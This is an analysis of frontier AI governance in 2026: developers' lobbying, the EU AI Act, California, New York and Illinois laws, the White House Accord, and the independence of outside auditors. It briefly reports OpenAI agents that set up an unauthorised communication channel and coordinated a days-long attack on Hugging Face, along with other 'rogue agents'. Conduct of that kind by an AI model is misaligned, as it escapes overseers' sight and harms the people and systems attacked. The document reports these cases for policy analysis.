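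Anthropic's donations of about $40 million went to candidates who want stricter rules, which fits its public position. But the amount is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem, because it is under 0.1% of the $65 billion in annual revenue the company was on course to earn. A strategic company hoping for favourable rules could easily have spent as much.

### Companies that warned and companies that didn't

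Overall, the companies that warned most have opposed binding rules less than those that dismissed the danger. Anthropic has the strongest record of supporting such rules, and Musk backed SB 1047. Meta opposed that bill and paid for campaigns against state regulation. Huang argued against separate state rules and later, in September, told Trump that companies could choose to pace themselves. This pattern counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation.

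Google is an exception. Hassabis signed the extinction statement, but Google opposed SB 1047 and asked for preemption, much as Meta did. There are also too few companies for a firm conclusion. Meta and Nvidia have commercial reasons to oppose such rules, since Meta releases open models and Nvidia sells chips.

Comparing OpenAI's positions over time avoids some of those problems. It asked for licences in 2023, when Altman was warning about extinction. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for relief from state laws in 2025, when it was saying much less about the danger. It asked for mandatory rules in 2026, when it was warning again. Its warnings and its support for regulation rose and fell together, the opposite of what we would expect if it used the warnings to avoid regulation. But both may have followed political conditions. Trump's return to office made talk of regulation unwelcome in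 2025, and the rogue agents made it hard to avoid in 2026.

None of this answers critics who say that the companies want regulation because it will keep rivals out, since those critics would expect Anthropic to support rules. Evidence for or against their theory has to come from the details of the rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) criticizes the compute threshold in draft legislation. It says that the draft, which Anthropic circulated in Congress, would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use and a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws.

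Anthropic's published framework applies that threshold only to developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with ten employees would almost certainly be exempt, though a challenger with $600 million in revenue would not. Without the revenue and spending test, the threshold would cover developers well below the frontier, and Hot Air's complaint would be much stronger.

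Hot Air also says the law would bind only American laboratories, while a Chinese model published in November came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index and Chinese open models cost as little as one-thirtieth as much. A law that slows Anthropic but not these competitors would be a poor way to close the market. Anthropic would do better if the government also kept Chinese companies from getting advanced chips and from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and Amodei called for action on both in his September essay. He cites national security as grounds for holding back China, but his company would also profit.

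OpenAI is asking for national rules that apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models. It doesn't want those rules used to restrict open models, which customers can run without paying OpenAI. A company seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to make that concession.

The waiting period would either protect the leading developer or help its rivals catch up, depending on how Congress worded it. Suppose one developer finishes a model 60 days before its closest rival finishes an equally good one, and the law requires a 90-day wait. If both must wait, the leader can start using its model to build the next one on day 90 and the rival on day 150, so the leader keeps its 60-day advantage. If the wait applies only to a model that beats every existing model, the rival doesn't have to wait and can start on day 60, 30 days before the leader.

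Two parts of Amodei's November plan would be costly for Anthropic. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the safety rules. A company seeking protection from regulation would normally ask for the opposite on both points. OpenAI has promised to support state bills only until Congress acts, so it could accept preemption later. Leading the Future will keep asking for preemption, and its spokesman notes that any AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. To get those votes, supporters may have to give up the states' powers or people's right to sue, and Anthropic would then have to decide whether it still wanted the law.

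## Who holds the powers in the rules and agreements made since 2023?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The powers that developers have lobbied over are instead in a European regulation, three state laws, a presidential order and several sets of promises. These show whether governments have delegated authority to developers, and whether developers have profited from it.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

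In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, and eight more joined them in September. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to publish what the models could and couldn't do. Each company decided which tests to run and what counted as passing. The White House could publicly criticize a company that broke its commitments but had no power to fine it.

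At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework stating how much risk of severe harm they would tolerate from a model. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that limit. Governments could offer their views, but each company chose its own limit and judged whether a model had crossed it.

Between these two agreements, President Biden gave the government one compulsory power. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government what they were training and to share their safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in January 2025.

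### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the best-known extinction warnings. The proposal covered uses of AI such as hiring and policing, and set no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added such duties during negotiations, and the law entered into force in August 2024.

Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

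The developer runs most of these tests. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through experts it appoints, and make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is fairly close to how governments regulate medicines, except that a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

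Control over the standards is more mixed. Independent experts wrote a detailed code of practice in 2024 and 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of the 2023 warnings, chaired one of the working groups, so a university scientist gained some authority over the standards. But the code, like the Seoul commitments, lets each developer define how much risk it will accept. The Commission can now challenge the level a developer chooses, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments.

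### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned much of the Seoul promise into law. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

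California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. But state officials can't block a release or make the developer accept less risk. A developer that sets itself easy rules and follows them may therefore be safer from penalties than one that sets ambitious rules and breaks them.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature originally approved. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification than the New York or California law by requiring safety audits, as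 Crowell & Moring note in their survey of the state laws.

The federal government has tried to weaken state authority without first replacing it. Trump's December 2025 executive order told agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit those states' access to some federal money, including broadband funds, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). The order left California's and New York's AI laws in place because an executive order can't repeal a state law.

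*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a bipartisan package in Congress that would override state laws on how developers build models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The package includes the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish information about frontier models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The package would therefore take power over frontier safety from the states without necessarily giving it to developers.

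### Voluntary review before release

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models with developers' consent when Trump signed an order extending this voluntary approach on 2 June 2026. He asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing and told federal agencies to develop benchmarks for how well models can hack, according to KIOS's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). This gave government a role in setting one technical standard, but the order expressly rules out using the testing scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

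Accounts of the timing differ, but a developer can refuse under either one. KIOS describes a review of up to 30 days before a model's public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes 30 days of access before a developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which then use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

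An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. A consultant cited by PPC Land said Trump delayed signing the stricter version after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that praised the final order.

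Not everyone who objected to the order wanted weaker oversight. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Engadget before the signing that an opaque review could let an administration use security as a pretext to hold back a model it disliked politically. Mandatory review would increase that danger unless Congress also limited the grounds for blocking a model and let the developer appeal.

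### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It fits on one page and begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of control:

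- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

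The four layers could catch mistakes, because an engineer who ignores an alarm would still have to get past the internal team, the auditor and the board committee. But all four depend on the company. It designs the controls, employs the team and chooses the auditor, and its directors decide what to do about a bad report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves.

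The Accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked why technology leaders should regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the Accord makes industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of safety failures. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

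The accord also covers few companies. The leaders of Microsoft, Amazon, Palantir and the chipmaker AMD were among those who attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

On 3 December administration officials and the six companies agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) listed from a White House statement:

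| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, which Semafor also calls nonbinding. A company that misses a deadline still faces no penalty under the Accord. The order of the dates is also odd, because each company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess.

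### The bill that failed the same day

Before the White House released the Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a much stricter bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to adopt safety plans and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

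Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. His objection shows that one powerful senator opposed the bill, but not how the other 99 would have voted.

Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He did not argue that developers should oversee themselves. He also wanted federal standards to address differing state laws, and was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

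Even a mandatory rule can leave an important power with the developer. Two weeks earlier, Senator John Kennedy had tried to pass a bill requiring every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch". The companies, not the government, would have decided when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill, partly because he thought such a broad requirement might apply to search engines and medical software.

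### What existing law allows

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI developers without a new AI law because it already enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents in its investigation of several leading AI companies. Companies cannot decline this investigation as they could a review under the June order.

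The investigation could also make the Accord more enforceable than it looks. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which favours the Accord's flexibility, notes that the FTC might be able to punish companies that break public promises. The FTC would have a plausible deception case against a developer that told customers an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had examined them. A case would be much harder to bring against a company that had only said it would "aim to" hold a board meeting and then didn't hold one.

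The FTC's power has other limits. It can usually seek fines only if a company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, and consumer law doesn't define how much risk of losing control of a model is too much. A company could run a very dangerous experiment without deceiving anyone, as long as it disclosed the experiment honestly.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. At its first meeting, in late October, the task force planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, and a system for laboratories to notify the government of hacks and other failures. It did not discuss new laws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

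### The powers side by side

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They committed themselves to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it six weeks after signing the Accord, under which companies write the standards.

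The Paris text is no easier to enforce. Developers promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who verifies compliance | Who can stop or punish |
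|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies, within broad promises agreed with the White House | Companies and experts they choose | Nobody with a legal duty to do so | Nobody outside the company |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | Each company, sometimes with outsiders | Nobody with a legal duty to do so | Each company, which promises to stop itself |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators, with a code by independent experts and some choices left to developers | Developers, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission | The Commission, through fines, restrictions or withdrawal |
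| California's SB 53 | Developers, within the state's requirements | Developers | State officials, mainly through reports | The attorney general, through fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers, within the state's requirements | Developers | A new state office | The state, through fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers, within the state's requirements | Developers | Safety auditors | The state, under its law |
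| CAISI and the June 2026 order | Federal agencies, for hacking benchmarks | Government, if the developer agrees | Government, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under the order |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The companies together | Each company | An auditor the company hires, and its board | The company's board |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | National authorities | Developers and independent evaluators | National authorities | Left to national law |
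| FTC investigation | Existing consumer law | Not applicable | The FTC | The FTC and the courts |

Developers do most of the testing everywhere, but the arrangements differ in who can punish developers. Europe and the states have taken that power, while federal officials have it only where an older law applies. Developers have kept the most influence over standards, even in California, where the state can punish a company for breaking rules that the company largely wrote.

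None of these arrangements requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing a frontier model. By that measure, frontier AI remains much less regulated than medicines.

### Did the warnings put developers in charge?

The Accord is the clearest recent case of a government giving developers authority, and it came from a president who called the danger a "hoax". In mid-September he also dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report in Business Standard. He thought regulation would hold the country back against China, and he trusted the executives as businessmen.

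Trump's preference also predated the warnings of 2026. He had cancelled Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025 and told officials to challenge state laws that December. Amodei, who had given the most prominent warning, had so little standing with Trump's supporters that Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman". If credibility on catastrophic risk had produced the Accord, Amodei should have had more influence over it than Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who thinks there is too much alarm. But Amodei wanted the government to require embedded evaluators, and the Accord instead lets each company choose its own auditor.

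With the June order, the same administration acted on a warning it believed. KIOS reports that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because the model could find and exploit security flaws, and that this decision alarmed officials and helped reverse the White House's hands-off approach. Trump, who had not wanted government review of new models, now asked for it. People in the industry who thought the review excessive then helped reduce it from 90 days to 30.

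That warning concerned hacking, not extinction, and officials could check it by asking the model to find flaws in real software. They might respond differently to a danger they can't test. Still, in this case a developer's warning moved some testing toward government.

In 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden required developers to share their test results with the government. The warnings can't fully explain this requirement, since ChatGPT had already drawn attention to AI. But taking the danger seriously did not lead the administration to leave testing entirely to companies.

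The Commission proposed the EU's law two years before the warnings, so they can't have prompted it. They may have strengthened its duties for developers of the most powerful models. Negotiators settled those duties in December 2023, after a year in which both ChatGPT and fear of extinction had been in the news. In November, France, Germany and Italy had proposed that these developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. The three governments were mainly worried that strict rules would hurt European companies competing with American ones, rather than that the models were dangerous.

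The American states fall between the federal government and the EU in how much power they leave to developers. California and New York passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks and gave themselves the power to punish developers, but let them write their own safety frameworks. This is the best evidence that developers who warned also gained influence over the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, partly to address catastrophic risks, and the states then built their laws around such documents. Dickinson's worry about companies promoting their internal practices as "best practices" applies well here. Still, developers lost some authority, though less than legislators might have taken, because the laws made limits they had set for themselves legally enforceable.

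Across these cases, governments that took the danger more seriously generally kept more power for themselves. There are too few cases to be confident about the cause. A government that already favors regulation may find a warning more convincing, and the EU has regulated technology companies more strictly than the United States in areas where nobody fears extinction.

### Did the Accord absorb the demand for a law?

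Critics argue that the warnings created a demand for action, and that the companies' promises let a reluctant government meet it with little effort. This explains the Accord better than the theory that Trump trusted the doomsayers.

There is good evidence that existential-risk warnings add to the pressure to regulate AI. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, dozens of members of Congress promoted proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation, and House Democrats discussed creating a committee on AI if they won the midterms. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. OpenAI's hacking incidents also added to the pressure, but the warnings plainly contributed.

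The first response in Congress was therefore to ask for more public authority. The Accord may then have weakened that demand, and House Speaker Mike Johnson gave critics some support for that view after the White House meeting. He praised the industry's "statement of principles" and promised that Congress would keep deliberating, but he did not commit to a bill. Senator Thom Tillis suggested asking the industry "what sort of self-imposed regs they think they can operate within".

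Congress had been failing to pass AI laws for years before the Accord. Three weeks before the signing, Hindustan Times reported little sign that a gridlocked Congress would pass one. On the morning of the White House meeting, before anyone signed, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations had stalled. The Accord therefore can't have caused the stall, although senators who knew the meeting was coming may have been waiting for its outcome.

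Supporters of regulation also remained active. Warner said two days later that he would keep pushing his bill. Senator Brian Schatz asked whether companies approaching the biggest share sales in history would voluntarily put safety before profit. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing of models on the same day as the Accord. The Accord's text leaves open the possibility that its steps may one day become law.

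The Accord probably made inaction easier to defend, but its effect on legislation may have been small. Suppose Congress had a 10% chance of passing mandatory review by the end of 2026, and the Accord halved it. Mandatory review would then have become five percentage points less likely. But the Accord also got Meta, xAI and Nvidia to promise external audits, which they might not have done otherwise. It moved a little authority away from developers if Congress was never going to act that autumn, but helped them keep a great deal of authority if Congress was close to acting.

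Congress could provide better evidence in 2027. The absorption theory will look much stronger if members who supported mandatory review in September begin to oppose it because the companies have hired auditors. If those members instead cite missed deadlines or bad audits as reasons to legislate, the Accord will have increased pressure for legislation, contrary to what the critics expect.

### Who has gained commercially?

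Developers that never warned of extinction have gained as much from federal self-policing as those that did. Meta and Nvidia signed the same Accord as Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it, so they can sell AI without making even those promises. If Anthropic's warnings helped bring about this light federal regime, all four companies benefited from warnings they didn't make.

The state laws mostly avoid favouring large developers over small ones. California does not require a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework, even if it trains a frontier model, though the start-up still has some lighter duties. These laws would be an effective barrier to entry only if the thresholds were much lower or the duties much more expensive.

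Large companies also have little to fear from the penalties. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with $65 billion in annual revenue earns in about eight minutes. A developer just above the $500 million threshold would earn it in about 18 hours. A serious company might worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

Europe's rules are harder on challengers because they don't exempt companies with low revenue that cross the 10^25 threshold. The maximum fine is also proportionally larger for a small firm. A firm with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while one with €60 billion could be fined up to €1.8 billion, or 3%. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so it might never impose the maximum on a small developer, but a cautious investor would still take that risk into account.

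The Accord can't directly shut anyone out, because it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed. Its standards could shut companies out later if Congress, insurers or large customers required everyone to follow the "best practices" that the six signatories write. The signatories' regular meetings also expose them to legal risk. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

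The June order may give some large businesses an advantage of a different kind. The "trusted partners" that receive early access to a model can repair their systems before criminals get the same tool. Anthropic's partners for Mythos included big technology companies and banks, and Fortune reported that Anthropic added another 150 organisations on the day of the order. A bank without early access would be more exposed than competitors that had it. But this advantage goes to a developer's customers, and there is a good security reason for it.

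There is little sign so far that any of these rules has driven a smaller developer out of the market, but most are too new to have done so. The Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, New York's law has not taken effect, and the Accord's first deadline has not passed. The critics' prediction about competition would gain support if developers began keeping their training compute just below a threshold, or if smaller developers withdrew models from Europe while larger ones kept theirs there.

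American developers benefit more immediately from being free to release a model without waiting for anyone's approval. Under Warner's bill, a company would have had to give the board access 45 days before each release, and in that time its customers could have moved to a rival whose newest model was already on sale. That freedom is valuable in a race, particularly to companies selling shares on the promise of fast growth, as Schatz pointed out. But American developers had it before anyone warned of extinction, and the warnings had not changed that by December 2026.

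## Do outside auditors take authority from developers or leave it with them?

Most Americans want independent experts to test frontier models, and the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator. A third-party auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer's safety claims or controls. It could take authority from the developer, or it could merely make the developer's decisions look more respectable. Much depends on the terms of the arrangement, which varied a lot in 2026.

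### Testing by contract and evaluators inside the company

In contracted testing, a developer gives an outside laboratory access to a model, often before release, and the laboratory tests it with questions or scenarios. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some tests measure abilities such as hacking, some look for bad behaviour such as lying, and others examine the company's safety procedures. The developer decides what to do about the results.

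The developer may also decide who sees an audit's results. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a 2025 agreement under which Scale, a private company, would test models using methods it developed with the US government's AI institute. Developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute. Later that year Meta, a developer whose models Scale might have tested, bought nearly half of Scale.

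Even a fully independent tester may miss the problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents. This is already a practical problem, since hundreds of agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

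The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September will be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and uses its models. An evaluator who is there for months could notice that managers had ignored a warning, which someone testing only the finished model would probably never learn.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory it assesses, a test Accenture would probably fail. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled. It is also discussing trials with nonprofits that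 would use their own money.

Outside evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if employees believe Balesni, they might tell an evaluator very little, even one who works in the company's offices.

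### Private regulators that compete for clients

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, want governments to make AI developers hire a private regulator. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee. They think legislatures are too slow to write technical rules for AI, and that industry standards leave choices about values to people whom voters can't remove. Under their proposal, governments would decide what regulation must achieve, and the private regulators would work out how to achieve it.

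One of their examples is the risk that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Government would set a goal, such as high confidence that terrorists couldn't get meaningful help from the model. A group of experts would then license testing companies whose methods met that goal, and by a fixed date every frontier developer would have to hire a licensed company. Developers could switch between these companies to get a better price or faster service. Government would check the results and could suspend or revoke a licence.

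Hadfield and Clark argue for this plan mainly on the grounds that investors put billions into making AI more capable but very little into tools for governing it, and that government isn't good at inventing such tools. A guaranteed market might persuade engineers to leave AI companies and start testing companies. Officials might then have to watch five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand developers. A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries, so a developer might satisfy all those governments with one set of tests, even if they disagreed about the details.

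Hadfield and Clark concede that private regulators might help their clients cheat in order to keep their business. They give two examples of the damage this kind of delegation can do:

- **Credit ratings:** Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies that rated the safety of investments had legal protection from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them.
- **The Boeing 737 MAX:** The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate before two of the planes crashed.

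They also say competition could fail if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. Frontier AI has nearly that few developers. If six developers shared three regulators equally, each regulator would have two clients and could lose half its income by refusing to approve a model.

*Both eyes open* uses a mathematical model to show how badly chosen payments could make this worse. Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator $1 million per developer, poor testing costs nothing, and the developer's fee is the same for both. The regulator then earns more by testing poorly. Government could offer it $3 million for every unsafe developer it catches, but if thorough testing persuades developers to behave safely, the regulator will catch nobody and lose its $1 million. *Both eyes open* recommends paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught. If that payment were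 also $3 million, a thorough regulator would be $2 million better off. But government would need enough expertise to discover what regulators had missed, so it couldn't hand over all the technical work.

Hadfield and Clark's plan works best when officials can count results, such as accidents involving self-driving cars. It is harder to apply to existential risk, because officials can't compare regulators by how many of their clients have permanently lost control of an AI. Officials would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, as the expert group would in the biological weapons example, and they might not discover a bad judgment until it was too late.

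Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary system in which a developer that met a private body's safety standard would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The developer would still be liable if its own model escaped during testing and began defrauding people. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company. He also worries that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise write the first safety standards for it.

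Ball's plan would give developers a valuable legal advantage in exchange for oversight by a private body they chose. He says the plan includes safeguards against these bodies competing to be lenient, but a developer that found them all too strict could still decline to take part. Ball later advised the White House, and Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that he announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. His proposal would protect his new employer, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

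### What California enacted

Ball was a fellow at the organisation Fathom when he published his plan, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) lists Fathom as the source of California's SB 813. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an earlier version that could have protected developers from liability for models that a private body had certified. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 protects developers much less. In a lawsuit against a developer over harm caused by a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

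Under SB 813, auditors can choose to qualify as independent verification organisations. To qualify, an auditor must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. It must then report every year on its methods and on any funding that bears on its independence.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, applies more widely. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) lists the main independence rules. An auditor can't take a job if its financial or business ties would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't review its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked at the audited company and was responsible there for the subject of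 the audit. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says the state can't expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", but these two laws still let a frontier developer do that. The day after Newsom signed them, he also signed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companies that operate companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). California was evidently willing to require outside audits, but it did so for harm to children rather than for catastrophe.

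The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both auditing laws because it didn't want California to have its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI risked little by supporting them, since it can decline an audit, and having one might help it in court.

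The laws may become stricter. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to open the register in 2027 and to work with national experts on further recommendations by mid-November. He asked whether verification organisations should work inside frontier laboratories and check developers' safety frameworks, and whether government should verify that developers can shut a model down. If California made such checks compulsory, developers could no longer choose whether to let an auditor in.

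### Five questions about independence

Five questions show how much authority an outside evaluator has:

- Who chooses it?
- Who pays it?
- What can it see?
- May it publish what it finds?
- Can its finding stop a release?

The first two questions concern whether the evaluator has a reason to please the developer. Access determines whether the evaluator can find a problem, and publication determines whether anyone else will hear about it. An evaluator could do well on all four and still have no power over the developer, so the last question matters most for regulatory authority.

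| | METR's review of the Hugging Face attack | The Accord's external auditor | Accenture at Anthropic | A licensed private regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | OpenAI had to let it in | The company | Anthropic | The developer, from those the government has licensed |
| Who pays? | Probably METR's donors | The company | Anthropic | The developer, because the law requires it |
| What can it see? | Part of the evidence | Not specified | About as much as an employee | Whatever the regulator's rules require |
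| May it publish? | Yes, and it did | It reports to the company's board | Not settled | Depends on the law |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | No public commitment to this | Only if government gives it that power |

METR is most independent in its funding and publishing. It is a nonprofit and has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. It also published its own report on how OpenAI's agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate and then coordinated an attack lasting several days, which a company worried about its image would have been unlikely to publicise.

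METR's later list of what a thorough investigation would need suggests that its access was weaker. METR also depends on developers in less obvious ways. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it has struggled to hire enough researchers. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs take jobs in the private sector. An evaluator may therefore need a developer's computers and will often have to recruit the developer's former employees.

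The Accord's auditor is a weaker check on developers than METR. A board committee will see its report, but the Accord gives the public no right to see it and the auditor no power to act on it. A conscientious board could still use an unfavorable report to overrule the chief executive. That would improve safety, but the authority would stay inside the company.

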